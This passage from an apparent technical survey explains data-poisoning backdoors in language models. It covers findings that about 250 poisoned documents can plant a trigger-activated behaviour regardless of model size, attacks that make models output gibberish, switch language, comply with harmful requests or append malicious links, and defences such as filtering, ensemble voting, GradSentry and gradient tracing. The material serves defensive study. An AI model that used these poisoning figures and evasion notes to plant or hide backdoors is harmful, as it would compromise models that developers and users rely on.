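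### What changes with text

The detectors that examine latent representations work on one class at a time, but web pages are not divided into classes. Treating the whole collection as a single class can hide the poison, because recipes, court rulings and computer programs differ from one another far more than pictures of deer do. In Draganov and colleagues' tests on language models, the planted behaviour largely survived the data-level defences, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE.

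Open-ended outputs also make a backdoor harder to define and measure. A backdoored model may produce gibberish, switch languages or comply with a harmful request, and it can word the same reply in many ways. Majority voting is also harder to apply, because two clean models rarely write identical paragraphs.

The third change is the cost of training. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large language model twice, as most of the image detectors would require, and retraining it for every sample, as RONI does, is infeasible. Fine-tuning sets often contain only thousands of samples, so a defender can examine each one more closely.

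### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied whether larger training sets dilute the poison. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. The largest therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice as many tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

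The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the planted behaviour was to write gibberish after it. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict, on average, as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model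 and 0.00016% for the largest.

To check that the result was not specific to gibberish, they continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin words. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the rate, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

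Fine-tuning gave similar results. One backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples required. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor reached a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples at every dataset size. The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

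attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned samples. According to this formula, a dataset of 100,000 samples requires only about five more poisoned samples than one of 1,000 for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the data too.

The number of poisoned samples an attack needs does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In one set of tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack needed 20 poisoned samples at a high learning rate and 90 at a low one. More complicated behaviours might also require more poisoned samples.

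Souly and colleagues trained no models above 13 billion parameters and did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the whole process of turning a model into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers reduced its success rate to nearly zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. These examples train the model directly against the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training might work similarly against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but a developer would not necessarily think to train against other behaviours. In earlier research cited in the paper, backdoors planted during fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in larger models.

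### Why a fixed number is a problem for filters

Earlier studies of pretraining attacks assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The attacker would then need more poisoned documents for a larger training set, and a filter could look for about the same share each time. If 250 documents are enough to attack any model, the poisoned share falls as the training set grows.

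Suppose every document has 1,680 tokens, the average length of the poisoned ones. The 250 poisoned documents then have to be found in collections of these sizes:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the training set | 7.1 million | 155 million |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Clean documents removed at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 7,100 | 155,000 |
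| Poisoned share of everything removed, if the filter finds all 250 | 3.4% | 0.16% |
| Gap that guarantees success for spectral signatures | 414σ | about 1,930σ |

The last row applies Tran and colleagues' condition to the whole collection as if it were one class. For 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, the condition required a gap of only 11.2σ.

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE remove one and a half times the expected amount of poison, so a developer who assumed a poison rate of 0.1% in the larger collection would discard about 232,000 documents to find 250 poisoned ones. Checking documents by hand would not give a better estimate of the poison rate, because a random sample of 100,000 documents would have only about a 15% chance of containing even one poisoned document.

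To expect 250 poisoned documents to remain after filtering, an attacker must plant 2,500 if the filter finds 90% of them, or 25,000 if it finds 99%. Some attackers could supply that many. Souly and colleagues calculate from Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia that an attacker could control about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. In a collection of 260 billion tokens, the same share would be about 700 million tokens, nearly 1,700 times as much text as the 250 documents contain. However, a larger attack may be easier to detect, as Qi and colleagues found when they increased the number of poisoned images.

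Souly and colleagues did not test any filter on their poisoned documents. A filter for improbable text would probably flag long runs of random tokens, but it would also flag many harmless web pages that contain corrupted text, tables or fragments of code. A document that switches from fluent English to fluent German would be harder to separate from ordinary bilingual pages.

### Screening data with an existing model

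A filter that runs before pretraining can use a model that someone else has already trained. Gupta and Passerone tested this idea on images in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026). Automated pipelines now collect much of the training data for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. One pipeline, LAION, produced 5.85 billion image-caption pairs by keeping web images that matched their captions well. Another starts from a small curated collection and searches 1.2 billion web images for similar ones. Both select images for quality or relevance, and a poisoned image can meet either standard.

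The proposed detector passes each image through ImageBind, a public model with 1.2 billion parameters, and gives the resulting vector to a simple classifier. To train and test the classifier, Gupta and Passerone used 500 normal images and 500 that they had altered. A support vector machine trained on 100 of these images classified the other 900 without error.

This takes much less computation than training a foundation model to learn which samples to remove. But the altered images had no trigger, only small pixel changes designed to make a classifier fail, so the result does not show that the detector finds backdoors. The detector also learned from examples of one known attack. It performed well against a simpler version of that attack but less well against one that searches for the smallest effective change.

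Gupta and Passerone report only how accurately the detector sorted images, and they did not train a foundation model on the filtered data. Most of their tests used equal numbers of normal and altered images, whereas poison in a web collection may be extremely rare. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would remove almost 6 million clean pairs from a collection the size of LAION's. An existing language model could score text documents in the same way, but it would need examples or a description of poisoned text.

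### Certifying a vote against 250 documents

In Deep Partition Aggregation, the winner must lead by two votes for every added document that the prediction is to withstand, so certifying it against 250 requires

lead ≥ 2 × 250 = 500 votes

The developer must therefore train at least 500 models, and 500 is enough only if they all agree. If the vote splits 80% to 20%, the lead is 60% of the votes, so the ensemble needs about 834 models. These numbers double if the developer certifies against 250 altered documents instead of 250 added ones.

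Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training all 500 would take about one five-hundredth of the computation needed for the single large model. But models this small write poorly and reproduce few facts, and voting cannot supply facts that none of them has learned. Giving each model as much data as the large one would require 130 trillion tokens and 500 times the computation.

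Fine-tuning data are easier to partition, because all the voting models can start from the same pretrained model. The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo used between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Certifying against that many requires a lead of 100 to 180 votes, and splitting 100,000 samples among 180 models would still give each about 555. The guarantee would not cover poison in the shared pretrained model.

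A much smaller ensemble might stop the attack, though without a guarantee. Suppose a developer splits the pretraining data among five models. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor and 250 were enough. If the same holds for each of the five models, an attacker must backdoor three of them to control the majority vote, which takes between 300 and 750 documents even if the attacker can choose where each one goes. The certificate for five models covers at most two poisoned documents. A worst-case guarantee can therefore greatly understate the protection, but an attacker who can supply 1,000 documents might still easily overcome a small ensemble.

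### Voting on one token at a time

Language models can vote on an open-ended answer one token at a time. Each model proposes the next token, the ensemble adds the most popular one to the text, and all the models continue from there. They never have to produce identical paragraphs independently. (TextGuard, which divides the words of each text among classifiers, needs a fixed set of labels.)

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test with 20 versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The training data recorded which answers people preferred, and the attack altered 10% of the samples to make the model insert a chosen subject into its answers. These are the attack success rates at two temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random:

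| Chosen subject | Low temperature, one model | Low temperature, 20 models | Higher temperature, one model | Higher temperature, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 37.1% | 3.0% |

The guarantee for 20 models covers at most ten added samples, but the ensemble withstood far more than that. Splitting the data probably left the poison rate in each part near 10%, but each model saw only about a twentieth as many poisoned samples as a model trained on all the data would have. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than the rate. Voting may also have helped, because the attack worked on the single model less than half the time. If the 20 models insert the subject at different points, it seldom wins a majority at any of them. A backdoor that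 succeeds almost every time would be a harder test.

A guarantee for a whole answer is also weaker than one for a single token. Suppose 20 models vote on each token of a three-token answer, and the winning tokens lead by 18, 16 and 4 votes. Changing these tokens would take more than nine, eight and two added samples respectively, so the whole answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if at most two samples are added. Longer answers are more likely to contain a close vote, often where two words would do equally well.

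*Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model* (2024) combines a large model that may be poisoned with a small one. This could help a developer who can check enough text to train a small model but not a large one. In tests on Llama 2 and Pythia, the weight given to each model affected both how often the ensemble reproduced a planted completion and how well it performed on ordinary tasks, so a developer has to trade one off against the other.

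### GradSentry

For fine-tuning data, a filter can afford to analyse every sample separately. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine the gradient, which describes how training on a sample would change the model's weights. They use the weights of the output layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score for every possible token. The gradient there is

G = Σ (p_t − e_t)h_tᵀ

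The sum runs over the tokens t of the sample. The vector p_t contains the model's predicted probabilities, e_t is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and h_t is the internal representation at that point. A token that the model already predicts well adds little to G.

The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient G for each sample, using the pretrained model before fine-tuning.
2. Keep the first eighth of the rows and columns to save time.
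3. Compute the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure the strength of the gradient along separate directions.
4. Divide each singular value by their sum, so that the results p₁ to p₁₆ add up to 1.
5. Compute the normalised entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
6. Plot a smooth curve of the scores of all samples and put the threshold at the lowest point between the peaks nearest 0 and 1. If there are no clear peaks, use 0.7.
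7. Remove every sample above the threshold and fine-tune on the rest.

The entropy is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all directions are equally strong. With four singular values instead of 16, a gradient with values of 90, 5, 3 and 2 has an entropy of 0.31, while one with values of 40, 30, 20 and 10 has an entropy of 0.92. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter would keep the first sample and remove the second.

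Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to have higher entropy because the model learns both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from them. The filter compares samples with one another only to set the threshold, so it does not depend on the poisoned samples forming a cluster.

They tested it on Llama-2-7B with four sets of questions and answers, each containing 3,401 or 5,000 training samples, 10% of them poisoned. The triggers were rare character strings, a complete sentence, different words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. In every case, the planted behaviour was to end the answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link. The ranges below cover the four triggers:

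| Dataset | Attack success without a filter | Attack success with GradSentry | True positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 50% to 99% | 0% | 100% | 70% to 73% |
| FreebaseQA | 94% to 99.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| CoQA | 95% to 99% | 0% | 100% | 99.6% to 99.7% |
| NQ | 96% to 99% | 0% | 100% | 97.4% to 97.7% |

Judging by the F1 scores for WebQA, 42% to 46% of the samples the filter removed were clean. These made up about 9% of all the clean samples. On unpoisoned data, the filter removed 10.6% of WebQA but less than 0.6% of each of the other three datasets. GraCeFul, an earlier filter that clusters gradients, removed fewer clean samples from poisoned WebQA data but missed about a tenth of the poison.

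GradSentry found all the poisoned samples at every poison rate from 1% to 90%, but its average F1 score was 82% at rates up to 5%, because wrongly flagging the same number of clean samples lowers the score more when there are fewer poisoned ones. Poisoned samples also had higher entropy than clean ones in six other models of about 6 to 9 billion parameters. The best threshold varied from about 0.70 to 0.80, so the filter calculates it separately for each dataset and model.

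The filter's performance depends heavily on which layer's weights it uses. Some weights in the middle of the network gave an F1 score of only 18.2%, the same as removing the entire dataset when 10% of it is poisoned.

### What GradSentry may be measuring

The gradient formula suggests a simpler reason for the high scores: GradSentry may be detecting longer and less predictable answers as much as backdoors. Each token adds at most one new direction to G. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a one-token answer produces a single nonzero singular value and an entropy of almost zero. All four attacks added the same long ending, with a link to which the model would assign low probability, to answers that were probably short. This would also explain why the type of trigger made so little difference.

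The adaptive test does not rule out this explanation. Zhao and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows the filter, adds ordinary sentences to the question and includes part of the correct answer before the malicious ending. GradSentry still detected every poisoned sample, and its F1 scores hardly changed. But the ending stayed the same, so its tokens still added all the same directions to the gradient. A backdoor that replaces one short answer with another would be a more informative test.

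Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search for poisoned samples with low entropy that still plant the backdoor. They expect this to be difficult because an attacker cannot adjust text tokens gradually, and because shrinking the gradient does not change its entropy. They did not test such an attack, and they claim robustness only against the one they tested.

They also leave pretraining to future work. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so scoring 155 million documents would take 36 to 90 days on one graphics processor, and longer if the documents are longer than the test samples. A large developer could divide this work among many processors. The false positives might be harder to deal with. Even at 0.06%, the lowest rate in the tests without poison, the filter would remove about 93,000 clean documents. Web pages are also far more varied than short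 answers to factual questions, so the rate could be much higher.

### Tracing a failure back to its training samples

A defender who has seen the backdoor in action can search for the training samples that caused it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, propose a method called representation gradient tracing for this purpose. It starts from a prompt and the bad answer that the model gave:

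1. Choose a layer of the network, usually the last or the one whose representations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. For every training sample, record the internal representation of the last token of the prompt.
3. Compute how the representation at the first token of the answer would have to change to make the answer more likely.
4. Join these two vectors into one, h.
5. Compute the same vector for the observed failure, and rank the training samples by their similarity to it.

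The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

score = h(training sample) · h(failure) / (‖h(training sample)‖ ‖h(failure)‖)

The representation describes how the model encodes the prompt, and the gradient describes how the model has to change to begin the answer. A training sample scores highly if its representation and gradient are both similar to those of the failure. Using both worked better than using either alone.

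For the backdoor test, Li and colleagues poisoned 250 of 5,000 instruction-answer pairs (5%) by putting the letters "TY" at the start of the prompt and an insult in the answer. After fine-tuning on this data, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed the planted behaviour on more than 99% of test prompts with the trigger.

Li and colleagues used these failures to rank the training data. For all three models, the 250 highest-ranked samples included, on average, at least 99.7% of the 250 poisoned ones. The best of the older methods found between 5% and 8%, little more than the 5% expected by chance. Those methods compare gradients with respect to the model's weights. These gradients depend strongly on the length of an answer and, in this test, differed little between clean and poisoned samples.

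Another test used 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 ordinary ones. Between 96.6% and 99.2% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were harmful. On a model with 70 billion parameters, 98.5% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were harmful, and the search took about five hours.

These results are much better than could be expected from a filter without knowledge of the attack, because the failure contains both the trigger and the planted behaviour. The researchers produced that failure by putting "TY" into their test prompts, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour in testing. The attacker decides when to use the trigger, so the first failure anyone notices may already have done harm. If the attacker needs to use the backdoor only once, there may be no failure to trace until the attack has succeeded.

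Someone must also recognise the answer as a failure, and a small security flaw in a long program may go unnoticed where an insult would not. The method ranks the training samples for any answer, including one that went wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so a person must inspect the highest-ranked samples before deleting them. In this test, the repeated "TY" would have made the trigger easy to recognise.

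Once a defender has observed a failure, they can search for its cause without estimating the poison rate, and a single failure may lead them to nearly all the samples that caused it. The developer can then remove those samples and repeat the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who know about it, and they describe applying it to pretraining sets of trillions of tokens as a substantial engineering challenge. Even if a search found 250 poisoned documents in such a set, the developer would still have to pretrain the model again or try to remove the backdoor with further training.
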